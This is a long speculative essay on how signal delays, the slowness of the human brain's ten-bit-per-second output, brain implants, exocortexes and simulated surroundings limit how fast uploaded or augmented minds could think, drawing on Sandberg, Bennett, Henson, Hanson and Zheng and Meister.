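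*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses published measurements of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain in 15 primates. The measurements imply that even the fast fibres took more than 5 ms to carry a signal across in two-thirds of the animals. Fibres of median thickness took more than 25 ms in about a quarter of them. If an upload's brain can work with a 5 ms delay between its halves, they could be up to 1,000 km apart at k = 1, 1 km apart at k = 1,000, and 1 metre apart at k = 1 million.

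The larger estimates also depend on few signals having to cross the mind for each thought. If two distant regions must exchange ten messages, each depending on the last, before the mind notices something, each message has 10 ms to arrive instead of 100 ms. The 20,000 km in the first table then falls to 2,000 km.

Delays in equipment along the route reduce the possible distance further. In 2012 Sandberg put the delay in one internet router at about 0.1 ms. For a mind running in real time, ten routers would use up a 1 ms allowance. At k = 100 the allowance shrinks to 0.01 ms, and a single router would take ten times that.

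### Minds the size of a city or a planet

In December 2002, Rüdiger Koch argued on the Extropians list that light-speed delays would make a mind spread over a global network extremely slow, whatever its design. He guessed that an AI could not be much bigger than the longest cables used in computer clusters. A larger one would become either a society of separate AIs or a single slow one, if it worked at all.

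Leitl replied that most of the communication would be local, as it is in the brain. He compared the brain with a computer the size of a city, which would be far larger but would carry signals 2 million times faster. He also proposed pipelining, or sending a steady stream of messages without waiting for replies. Each spike would carry its destination and the time it occurred.

Pipelining keeps the processors busy, but it doesn't make any message arrive sooner. Someone can post a letter every day without waiting for replies, but if they need an answer before taking the next step, they still have to wait for a full round trip. Pipelined spikes must arrive before the receiving neurons need them, so the limit L still applies.

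Koch and Leitl were both largely right, but about minds of different sizes. A signal in optical fibre crosses a 20 km city in 0.1 ms, a tenth of the time a signal in a fast nerve fibre takes to cross a brain. It takes 100 ms to reach the opposite side of the Earth, a hundred times as long as in the brain. A planet-sized mind with mostly local connections could still do a lot of fast work within each city, but work that involved the whole planet would be slow.

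Sandberg took the idea further in 1999 with designs for "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. He measured how spread out a system is by the number of basic steps its parts complete while a signal crosses it:

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step).

For a human brain, S is about 1, because a signal crosses it in about the time of a neuron's shortest step. One of his designs, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km, processors that switch in about a trillionth of a second, and an S of about 40 billion. In Zeus, only clusters of processors up to 0.3 mm wide would be as tightly connected, relative to their speed, as a human brain.

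Even so, light crosses Zeus in 0.06 seconds. If τ is 100 ms, the whole sphere could act as one mind at up to k = 1.7. Sandberg put the processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and filled the interior with their long connections, which take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors.

Larger designs would run well below human speed. Light takes almost half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter, which limits k to about 0.2. Sandberg's second design is a swarm of machines around a star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. A signal between two distant machines takes 11 minutes on average, so an event that takes 100 ms in a brain would take that long in the swarm.

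Individual uploads living in such a swarm would not have to be slow. In 2012 Sandberg wasn't worried that energy limits or delays would make them run below real time, since a great deal of energy is available within the 300 km that one mind could occupy. A giant computer is therefore much better suited to running many compact minds than a single enormous one.

### What late reports cost

A compact mind can still have distant sensors. Suppose it has one camera 100 km away and another 10,000 km away, both connected by fibre. Their pictures arrive 0.5 ms and 50 ms late. At k = 1,000, the mind experiences these delays as half a second and 50 seconds. If both cameras record something at the same moment, the mind sees the nearer camera's picture 49.5 seconds of its own time before the other.

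Human perception may deal with smaller delays of this kind by waiting. In *Brain Time*, Eagleman (2009) notes that when someone touches your nose and toe at the same time, you feel both touches together, although the signal from the nose reaches the brain well before the one from the toe. He suggests that the brain may delay perception until the slowest information arrives. In vision, this delay seems to be about 100 ms. Early television engineers accidentally found a similar tolerance when viewers didn't notice that sound and pictures were up to about 100 ms out of sync. If Eagleman is right about touch, tall people may perceive events slightly later than short people, a prediction he calls bizarre but testable.

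A fast mind that waited 100 ms of its own time for signals to arrive could use fibre-connected sensors up to 20 km away at k = 1,000, or 20 metres away at k = 1 million. It could use more distant sensors by waiting longer, but everything it perceived would then be delayed by as much as the slowest signal.

A fast mind doesn't always have to wait for reports from all its sensors, however. Eagleman points out that the parts of the brain that control movement act as fast as they can, before awareness has caught up. A fast mind could likewise respond to a nearby sensor at once and add the distant reports as they arrive. Electronic sensors can also attach the exact time to each report, so the mind can put events in order afterwards. It only has to wait when it needs to know the order before it acts.

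The brain has no such labels and has to learn what delays to expect. In one of Eagleman's experiments, people pressed a key that set off a flash of light, and the researchers secretly added a delay of about 200 ms between the two. Once people were used to the delay, it was suddenly removed, and they believed the flash had come before they pressed the key. An upload with its original brain structure might make the same mistake whenever congestion on its network eased, so a steady delay would be less trouble than a shorter one that kept changing.

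A delay can feel very long to a fast mind without making the report less accurate than it would be for a slow one. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 1.5 metres in 50 ms, so a picture that is 50 ms old shows the car 1.5 metres from its current position. The error is the same for a person running at k = 1 as for one running at k = 1 million, even though the second person waits almost 14 subjective hours for the picture. The faster mind also has more time to think about what the picture shows.

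Distant sensors would also supply less information per second of the mind's time. At k = 1 million, a connection that carries a gigabyte per second would deliver only a kilobyte per subjective second, and a one-megabyte photograph would take about 17 subjective minutes to arrive. Sandberg explained in 2018 that if a camera takes a thousand times as many pictures per second, each picture gets a thousandth of the light, and random variation begins to obscure the image. A very fast mind would therefore see a dim, noisy world unless it waited to combine many pictures.

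### Fast cores and slow edges

In his 1999 paper, Sandberg wrote that an uploaded mind whose parts were too far apart would have to slow down to keep them synchronised. That follows if every part has to contribute to every thought, but several designs don't require this.

In October 1998, Mark Grant asked on the Extropians list how fast anyone could think if light took nearly a second to cross their brain. Den Otter replied that a Jupiter brain could run its "essential self" on a small part of its mass. The other parts could store backups or work on less urgent problems, much as unconscious processes do in a person. These parts would probably run more slowly than the core, which would have plenty of time to react if something went wrong.

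Sandberg's own solution reverses the fast and slow parts. Small local units do most of the processing quickly, and slower systems that span many units make adjustments when needed. He thought this was how people react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow. The highest level of a very large mind would be its slowest part, but it would feel as if it were acting in real time, because the lower levels would already have done most of what it wanted.

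Den Otter's arrangement suits a mind that mainly writes or does mathematics, because nearly everything it needs fits in a compact core, where its central thinking can run at full speed. Sandberg's arrangement suits a mind that runs a power grid across several continents. Its most important decisions may depend on information from all of them, in which case a fast core would spend much of its time waiting, and a slow top level would sacrifice little speed.

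Either design can reduce the traffic by processing information where the sensors are. A unit beside a camera could recognise a person and send a few words instead of the pictures. It could also respond by itself, like the local units on Leitl's spacecraft. But the core then relies on the unit's decisions, and to see anything the unit left out, it has to send a request and wait for a full round trip.

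The core could also predict what its sensors are about to report. If a distant camera is following a train, the core can work out where the train should be by now and use that position. The camera needs to send a message only if the train does something unexpected. This works well for trains and satellites but badly for things like conversations, which are hard to predict. After a wrong prediction, the mind may have to redo whatever it decided in the meantime. With a delay of 50 ms, it could lose 50 seconds of thought at k = 1,000, or nearly 14 hours at k = 1 million.

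In the same 2002 post, Bradbury similarly suggested that people on the mailing list collect a day's messages from Europe, the Americas and Asia before writing one reply that drew them together. Quick replies could still correct errors of fact. A mind spread over a large area could work the same way, answering simple questions locally at once and taking longer over anything that needed information from all its parts.

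### Fast minds far from one another

Delays matter more when the distant thing is another fast mind. In 50 ms a car barely moves, but a person running at k = 1 million lives through 14 hours and may change their mind several times.

Henson used this to work out how large a community of fast uploads could be. He assumed that people can hold a telephone-like conversation if the round trip takes no more than two seconds of their own time. At k = 1, they can be 300,000 km apart. At k = 1 million, the limit is 300 metres, so Henson pictured a sphere of that diameter deep in the ocean, where cold water could carry away the heat.

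He allowed each upload a 10 cm cube and arranged the cubes in one layer over the surface of the sphere, which has room for about 28 million people. Making everyone ten times faster shrinks the sphere's diameter by a factor of 10, and so cuts its surface area and possible population by a factor of 100. At k = 100 million, only 2,800 people could live close enough to talk. Fast communities would be small unless uploads also filled the inside of the sphere and found a way to keep it cool.

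Some of the delays Henson gave for longer distances are too large. He correctly wrote that a signal takes 2/15 of a second to go round the Earth at the speed of light, but at k = 1 million this is about one and a half subjective days, not the three he gave.

| Round trip | Clock time | Subjective time at k = 1,000,000 | Henson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the other side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days | 3 days |
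| To the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1 month | 2 months |
| To the far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years | 2,169 years |
| To a spacecraft 10 light years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The corrections don't affect Henson's 300-metre limit, but they weaken one of his arguments. He thought 2,000 years was too long for members of one society to wait for an answer. The corrected wait of 63 years is still very long, but people who expect to live for millions of subjective years might put up with it.

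Cannell's blog post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes the same effect as a slower speed of light. Light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second to a mind at k = 1 million, and at 30 cm a second to one at k = 1 billion (Cannell gives 300 cm, which is ten times too high). He argues that when news took months to travel, people thought of new ideas much faster than they could spread them, and languages and cultures grew apart. Now that messages cross the world in a fraction of a second, cultures may be growing together. Cannell expects very fast minds to reverse this trend, making a world government or a single world market unlikely.

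The historical comparison is looser than he suggests. At k = 1 million, a message between distant parts of the Earth would take two or three subjective days. Before the telegraph, ships took much longer to carry a message across an ocean, and merchants and governments still managed to work together. At k = 1 billion, the same message would take several subjective years, and his prediction is more plausible. Fast people could also slow down to stay in touch, or work on other things until a reply arrived.

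### Do the parts have to be active at the same moment?

A scattered mind might work well and still not have a single stream of experience. In his preprint, Bennett argues that it can have one only if its parts are close enough together.

Imagine seeing a red alarm clock and hearing it ring. Under the weaker condition, Arpeggio, it is enough that the brain states for "red", "clock" and "ringing" each occur at some time within a short window, perhaps one after another. Chord, which Bennett favours, requires an instant at which all three are present together. It also requires the parts of the brain involved to exchange signals in both directions within the window. From this he derives a limit on the distance D between the farthest parts:

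D ≤ κ × v × θ.

Here θ is the length of the window, v is the signal speed and κ depends on which parts have to communicate directly. If every part has to exchange signals with every other, each round trip must fit into θ, so the parts can be at most ½vθ apart and κ is ½. If they all communicate through a central hub, each part can be up to ½vθ from the hub, so parts on opposite sides can be up to vθ apart and κ is 1.

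This is the size limit again, with κ × θ in place of τ. Bennett doesn't calculate this limit for fast uploads, but their brain states would last only 1/k as long, so the window should shrink from θ to θ/k. If θ is 50 ms and the parts communicate through a hub over optical fibre, an upload could be up to 10,000 km wide in real time, 10 km at k = 1,000 and 10 metres at k = 1 million. Most single-site computers would easily meet the limit at k = 1,000.

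Bennett argues that choosing a longer window isn't enough to escape the limit. The window has to be long enough for signals to cross the mind, but if the mind depends on its states overlapping in time, the window can't be longer than those states last. In an ant colony, signals move at around a centimetre a second, so they take more than 15 minutes to cross 10 metres, far longer than any state of an ant's brain lasts. Bennett thinks that a mind too large for its signals to cross in time becomes a committee, whose members take turns instead of sharing one experience.

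Bennett's case for Chord rests partly on brain recordings. When people consciously notice an image, rhythms in distant areas of the brain briefly synchronise more than when the image goes unnoticed. In dreamless sleep, magnetic stimulation produces a strong response where it is applied, but the response doesn't spread. He also argues that Arpeggio is too permissive, because a river or an old rock could count as conscious if the window were long enough and there were no other conditions.

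The recordings suggest that conscious brains coordinate over long distances, but they don't show that the parts of an experience must all be present at the same instant. The parts might only need to influence one another within the window. That middle position would rule out most of the rivers and rocks, and it would give the same size limit, since Bennett's proof uses only the exchange of signals. He also built a simple computer model that breaks up near the predicted size. But a moment in the model is defined as unified only if the signals get back in time, so the result can't show whether consciousness has the same requirement.

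κ is another weak point. If each part only has to communicate with its neighbours, κ grows with the number of steps from one end of the mind to the other. A long chain of neighbours could then be as large as anyone liked and still satisfy the formula, although no signal would cross it within the window. Before the formula can limit the size of a mind, someone has to show which parts really need to communicate with which.

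A further difficulty is that people still experience themselves as one mind after surgeons cut the connections between the halves of their brain, as Sandberg noted in 1999. Either the remaining routes between the halves are enough to unify the mind, or feeling unified isn't good evidence that all the parts are working together.

Chord could also be a problem for an upload that fits in one room. An ordinary processor updates its neurons a few at a time, so the active states belonging to one experience may never occur at the same time. Bennett raises this problem for language models in data centres, which have fast enough connections but do much of their work in sequence. However, an upload's computer would keep each neuron's latest state in memory, and Bennett shows that states overlap if they last until the end of the window. Such an upload would therefore meet his condition only if a number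 stored in memory counts as an active part of the mind. Hardware with a separate circuit for every neuron would avoid this question. An upload that didn't meet the condition could still think and answer questions at the same speed, but on Bennett's view no single subject would be having the thoughts.

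## Would a mind that keeps its biological brain be held to that brain's pace?

An upload can run as fast as its hardware and connections allow. An augmented mind also contains living neurons, which nobody knows how to make much faster. The more often its work has to pass through those neurons, the closer it stays to what James Rogers called "tissue speeds".

### Three designs

The simplest augmented mind is a brain that uses fast tools, such as an AI system. The person asks for something, the tool works on it, and the person receives the answer through their eyes, their ears or an implant.

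A second design joins the brain to an exocortex. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) expect the exocortex to work with the brain as seamlessly as the brain's own parts work with each other.

In the third, artificial parts replace the brain piece by piece until nothing living is left.

| Design | What still runs through neurons | What can run faster |
|---|---|---|
| Brain with fast tools | Choosing what to ask, taking in the answer and judging it | The tool's own work |
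| Brain with an exocortex | Every thought in which the living cortex takes part | Work the exocortex does by itself |
| Brain replaced piece by piece | Everything that the remaining living regions do | Very little until a self-contained part, or the whole brain, is artificial |

### How much the brain holds up a task

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report. She spends three deciding what matters and weighing the evidence, and seven looking things up, calculating and drafting. If a tool does the seven hours of work 100 times as fast, that work takes about four minutes, but the report still takes just over three hours. Because the steps left to her biological brain took 30% of the original time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup of the whole job to 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, however fast the tool is.

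Now suppose she only sets the goal and checks the result, which takes her six minutes, or 1% of the original time. With the same tool, the report is ready in 12 minutes, 50 times as fast as before.

| Brain's share of the original time | Tool 10 times as fast | Tool 100 times as fast | Tool 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
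| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The brain's share is hard to get down to 1%, because checking takes time too. At a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute, the analyst would need more than an hour to listen to a 10,000-word report, which alone would keep the speedup below 10. She could listen to a summary or let a second tool do the checking, but she would then leave more of the judgement to machines.

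Her attention also limits how many reports she can produce. If each one takes six minutes of her time, she can produce at most ten an hour, however many tools she has.

The biological brain would take up the smallest share of the work in large jobs with a simple goal and a result that is easy to check. A mathematician might spend an hour stating a conjecture, then leave a tool to do ten years' worth of work on the proof and a computer program to verify it. Her brain would delay the job very little. A novelist who cares about every sentence would gain much less from such a tool.

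### Ten bits a second

A direct connection to the brain may not shorten the brain's share of the work, even though typing and talking are slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from most of a century of experiments and competitions, and concluded that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

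A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so they calculate that the typist produces 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist presses the keys don't count, because they don't change the text. At that rate, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

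Slow hand movements don't seem to be the reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It takes 65 bits to specify one arrangement of the cube, so he took in about 12 bits a second while hardly moving. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

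The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second measured by its sounds, but about 13 measured by its words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) put the capacity of the process that selects what reaches conscious attention at only 3 to 4 bits a second.

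The senses take in far more information than behaviour carries. One colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore estimate that people use about one bit in every 100 million. The ratio is smaller further along the visual pathway. They put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives an estimate of 10 million for the retina's output, which is still a million times the rate of behaviour.

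Zheng and Meister can't explain the gap. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does, and a model circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions. They think much of the gap comes from people thinking about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though they would gain a lot from examining several at once. If the brain already has far more neurons than it needs to think at this pace, attaching more may not speed it up.

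An upload would probably have the same bottleneck, but it would speed up with everything else. At k = 100, the uploaded typist would produce 1,000 bits per second of clock time, while the typist with a living brain would still produce 10.

### What a better implant could speed up

Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is meant to give people a high-bandwidth connection to AI because communicating through the fingers is "just too slow". Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just use a telephone instead of an implant.

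The implants they cite were slower than even that rate. One from 2021 decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. One from 2023 decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about 5 bits a second by the same calculation. Devices that don't require surgery can be slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, people using the Brainfingers interface managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, against 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. Interfaces could therefore improve a good deal before the brain became the limit, but most of that improvement would only bring a paralysed person to the speed of someone without paralysis.

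A direct connection could also cut out the time it takes to move. In the bull's-eye test, the movement took about 100 of the 231 ms. An implant that detected the decision with no delay would leave 131 ms, so the person would respond at most 1.8 times as fast. If the implant needed 50 ms to record and interpret the signals, the gain would fall to 1.3 times, and at 100 ms it would disappear. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) still lists excessive delay among the practical problems of implants that both record from the brain and stimulate it.

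Jiang argues that adding electrodes brings diminishing returns because a recording contains many things the person doesn't mean to say or do. The brain's language areas may activate several candidate words at once, and the person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. A better implant picks up more of these signals, but the person still has to choose and confirm the right one. Jiang expects some of the early gains to come from software that predicts the person's choices, which can reduce the number of confirmations. Later gains depend more and more on how quickly the person can form intentions.

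There may be a physical reason why the brain can't do this much faster. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. According to Jiang, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles set the pace. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within a similar time, whatever the size of the brain. If so, an implant that bypassed the muscles would still be reading a brain that evolved to work at their speed. But Jiang admits that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour remains possible.

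### Objections to the ten-bit limit

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Conscious tasks are the ones that matter to someone who wants to think faster.

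Matt Angle gives another reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He argues that reading a slow signal can require a fast recording, just as a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. He also calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits a second, if each group has ten possible positions and the description changes ten times a second.

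Angle is clearly right about recording, and Jiang makes the same point. The 465 bits are weaker evidence, because they measure how many positions a body could take, and people don't choose the position of every joint separately ten times a second.

Angle's main argument is about experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice conveys one bit. A paralysed person could play by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss nearly all the fun. This is a good reason to build implants that carry much more than 10 bits a second, but it isn't evidence that anyone would think faster with one. Angle remarks that if Zheng and Meister are right, the best candidate for replacement may be "our thinking".

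The narrow channel also makes it harder to hand work over to a tool. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) divides the amount of computing a system does by the amount it can communicate, and gets roughly 10 for a desktop computer and 10¹⁶ for a person. People make up for their limited communication by guessing what others mean from very little. For example, if someone comes home to find their partner silent on the sofa, and knows that the partner's mother is seriously ill, they can make a hot drink and be understood without a word. A tool that can't guess as well needs longer instructions and more checking, so the brain takes up a larger share of the total time.

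### Growing into an exocortex

With an exocortex, a person would not have to put every thought into words. In Sotala and Valpola's account, areas of the cortex constantly compete over what to represent. Each area supports some of its neighbours' candidate representations, and the one with the most support wins, which is how attention settles on a single object. An exocortex could take part if it followed the same rules and had enough connections to the brain for either one to change which candidate wins.

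About 200 to 250 million fibres join the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex (an artificial extension of the brain) would need at least millions of connections. One implant they cite had 96 electrodes, roughly 10,000 times too few. The brain and the exocortex would also have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which would take at least days and more likely months or years.

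Sotala and Valpola don't say how fast the combined mind would think, but their account implies a limit. If the living cortex takes 100 ms to settle on something, that is equivalent to 100 seconds for an exocortex at k = 1,000. The exocortex could do a lot on its own in that time, but any thought that needs both sides would be held to the pace of the living cortex.

They also suggest that an exocortex could eventually support several conscious trains of thought at once. They think a brain can't do this because the patterns of activity would interfere with one another. The person could then examine several chess moves at the same time, as long as the extra trains of thought stayed out of the living cortex.

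### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Gradual replacement has a stricter timing requirement. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how tiny robots could learn to imitate neurons and then replace them one at a time. For the person to notice nothing, each new part has to interact with its neighbours "in just the same way that the previous component did", which includes acting at the same moments.

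*Substrate Independence 101*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, describes sensors that would turn the output of living cells into data for the artificial neuron, and other devices that would turn the neuron's response back into something the cells could use. Signals that arrived too soon or too late could disrupt the brain. If the computing took place outside the head, the wireless link would add a delay, although according to the essay this should be negligible if the person carries the computer.

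An artificial neuron might work out its response in a microsecond, but if the cell it replaced took 20 ms, it would have to hold the response back for the other 19.999 ms. Every artificial neuron would have to wait like this, so a person with 99% of their neurons replaced could still be running at k = 1.

Under Amdahl's law, this person's maximum speedup depends on how much of the original time needs living tissue, not on how many neurons are still alive. The limit would be a hundredfold if the living 1% of the brain accounted for only 1% of that time. But if that 1% is active throughout and the rest keeps needing its signals, nearly all the original time still depends on living tissue.

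A part of the brain can speed up before the rest only if it does a lot of work between exchanges with its neighbours. A region that received a chess position and sent back a move could search for the move as fast as its hardware allowed, but a region that exchanges signals with living neighbours every few milliseconds would have to wait for them. Few natural regions are likely to be as self-contained as the chess example, since most connections in the large brain models described earlier led out of a neuron's own small block. A region that answered sooner than the original would also behave differently, so the rest of the brain would have to learn to use it.

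Replacing the whole cortex might not be enough either. Sotala and Valpola note that the brain's other regions would also need replacements. Until then, they would call the person a partial upload, and the deeper living regions could still limit the mind's speed. Once the last of those regions was replaced, the mind could go, perhaps overnight, from k = 1 to whatever speed its hardware allowed.

This is a problem for people who want gradual uploading in order to keep up with machines. IEET's essay supports it partly so that humans can match AI's speed of thought. But the process might take years, with most of the extra speed coming at the end, while someone who uploaded through a scan would not have to wait.

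### Giving up the biological core

Chalmers thinks that to match the speed and capacity of machines, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". He gives little argument for this, but the timing problem supports it, at least for thoughts that involve the whole mind. But on a long job with a simple goal, a person with a biological brain and good tools might come close to a machine's speed.

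Sotala and Valpola don't really disagree with him. They expect the exocortex to take over more and more functions as the brain ages, until the brain dies and the person exists only in the exocortex. Their route has a speed advantage over replacing brain tissue. A replacement part has to reproduce the timing of the tissue it replaced, but an exocortex is an addition, so it could do fast work on its own from the start.

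### Whose speed counts?

When the analyst's tool finishes a report 50 times as fast, she is like a company director with very quick staff, and few people would say that she is thinking 50 times as fast. An exocortex is a less clear case. Sotala and Valpola expect that having one do part of your thinking "would not feel like anything in particular", because people are not aware of where in the brain they think. The answer to a hard calculation might come to mind like any other thought. Such a person would seem, even to themselves, extremely quick at some things and ordinary at others.

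Jiang offers a test that could separate the two kinds of speed. Something a device reads from the brain becomes the person's own statement only when the person recognises and confirms it. By this standard, an augmented mind can express itself only as fast as its biological brain can confirm each statement. The person could approve a class of decisions in advance, much as people let a bank pay their bills. Decisions would then be made faster, and the person might still be responsible for them, but would not have thought about most of them.

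The hardest case is an exocortex with its own conscious train of thought. At k = 1,000, it would live through about 11 months during an eight-hour night. Sotala and Valpola expect each train of thought to pass its memories to the others through changes in shared synapses. They compare this with animals that sleep with half the brain at a time, where the half that slept remembers what happened only after both halves have been awake together. How soon the biological brain could recall those 11 months after waking would depend on how fast its own synapses can change.

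## Does dealing with the physical world hold a mind to human speed?

An upload has no living tissue to limit its speed, but it still needs things to see and hear, some kind of body and usually other people. In the physical world, none of these speed up just because the upload thinks faster. Some critics think this makes the idea of a sped-up upload incoherent. Others accept that an upload could think fast but doubt that it would get much done.

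### Myers' objection

The biologist PZ Myers has studied zebrafish brains under electron microscopes. His 2012 Freethought Blogs post, *And everyone gets a robot pony*, mostly argues that nobody could preserve and scan a human brain well enough to copy it. He also criticises the idea of speeding up the copy. Nerve fibres differ in how they carry signals, some cells respond to slight differences in when their inputs arrive, and synapses can strengthen or weaken depending on that timing. He asks how anyone could "tweak the clock speed" without disrupting all of this.

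Several readers replied that the timings are part of the simulation, so they all speed up together. One of them, Marcus Ranum, at first sided with Myers, arguing that an accurate simulation of a car engine should break down at 10,000 revolutions a minute because a real engine would. He later withdrew the objection. Another reader compared a faster simulation to a film played at double speed. The audience finishes a 90-minute film in 45 minutes, but the characters still talk and walk at their usual pace by their own clocks. Similarly, a simulated engine that turns 1,000 times per simulated minute still does so when the computer runs the simulation ten times faster.

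He had made a better point from his experience of moving an operating system to faster hardware. Software that relies on a disk being ready after a certain number of clock ticks can fail if the disk suddenly takes 100 times as many. This kind of problem arises only where a fast system interacts with something outside it that hasn't sped up. Myers restated his own objection along those lines, writing that speeding up the brain would "mess up the inputs from outside" and that a brain without any inputs would go insane.

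Slow inputs are a serious problem for a fast upload. A man's voice vibrates about 120 times a second. At a speedup of k = 100, an upload listening through a microphone would receive 1.2 vibrations per second of its own time, and people can't hear anything below about 20. If it reached for a cup with a robot arm, a half-second movement would last 50 subjective seconds. Because the brain steers a movement by watching and feeling it, the upload would keep correcting an arm that had hardly moved.

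Cutting the upload off from the world would be worse. In experiments described by The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, the psychologist Donald Hebb paid students to lie down all day in goggles, gloves and helmets that removed most sensation. Most gave up after two or three days because they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate.

Carl Shulman, who later wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, replied to Myers that an upload's surroundings can be a virtual world, sped up by the same factor as its brain. The upload couldn't chat with people in real time, but it could exchange text, sound and video files with them and play the files at its own speed. A recorded voice would then sound normal, and the upload would only have to wait for the person to finish talking.

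Myers also thought the simulation would need a sped-up model of the whole universe. A reader answered that everyday mechanics would be enough to keep an upload sane, unless it had a physics laboratory. Myers had a stronger point about the rest of the body, since hormones and physical sensations affect how a brain works. Schons also lists hormones among the things a brain emulation must model, and notes that no existing model includes everything on his list. But an upload with the wrong hormones would malfunction at k = 1 too, so this is an objection to uploading in general and doesn't show that a working upload couldn't run faster.

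### What fast surroundings cost

If an uploaded mind runs k times faster, the computer must also simulate its virtual world k times faster. This adds very little to the computation already needed to simulate the brain, but the time it takes to render each frame is a bigger problem.

Jacob Cannell, who worked on computer graphics, estimated that the graphics chips of the time needed at least a million clock cycles to draw one picture. On a chip running at 3 billion cycles a second, a million cycles take a third of a millisecond. The table's figures are for an upload that sees 60 pictures per second of its own time.

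| Speedup | Pictures per second of clock time | Delay in the upload's time |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 60 | 0.0003 seconds |
| k = 100 | 6,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| k = 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| k = 1 million | 60 million | 5.6 minutes |

More chips can draw more pictures at once, but they don't shorten the delay, because the steps in drawing each picture follow one another. At k = 1,000, the upload would see the view change a third of a second after turning its head, which would be unpleasant but tolerable. At k = 1 million, it would wait more than five minutes.

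Purpose-built circuits could draw simpler pictures in far fewer cycles. Someone suggested to Cannell that the computer could skip the pictures and directly stimulate the parts of the simulated brain that represent "black" and "dog". This would require knowing how that brain represents a dog, which an uploader who only copied the wiring wouldn't know. Hal Finney's worry about living in a cartoon therefore becomes more plausible at very high speeds, even for an upload with plenty of processing power.

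Simulating company would also take a lot of computing, because a virtual friend who can hold a proper conversation needs about as much as the upload itself. For this reason, Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects that virtual worlds will usually do without intelligent characters. A fast upload would have to find its friends among other uploads running at the same speed.

A virtual world is also of limited use for work. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson points out that uploads can relax in any world they like, but a virtual workplace has to reflect the real things the work is about. An engineer can test a bridge in a simulation because people already understand steel, but a chemist who wants to know what a new drug does to a liver needs either a real liver or a simulation so detailed that it might take longer to run than the experiment.

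### Bodies that can keep up

Suppose a person takes half a second to reach for something half a metre away. An upload at k = 260 with a full-sized robot body would want to do this in less than 2 milliseconds. Its hand would have to average 260 metres a second and would exceed the speed of sound partway through. The required force rises with the square of the speedup, so the arm would need 67,600 times as much force as a human one.

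Hanson's solution is a smaller body. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that a limb has a natural period, the time it takes to swing or spring back and forth. For small movable parts of the human body, this is a fraction of a second, similar to human reaction times. Reacting faster would sometimes help, but not often enough to justify a faster brain. A smaller body has shorter periods, so a faster brain becomes worth having.

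The relation between size and speed comes from treating a limb as a weight on a spring. If every length in the body shrinks by a factor of s, the limb's mass falls by s³. Its stiffness falls only by s, because thinning the limb makes it less stiff but shortening it makes it stiffer. The period depends on the square root of mass divided by stiffness, so it falls by √(s³/s), which is s. A body 1/260 as tall as a person can therefore move its limbs 260 times as fast.

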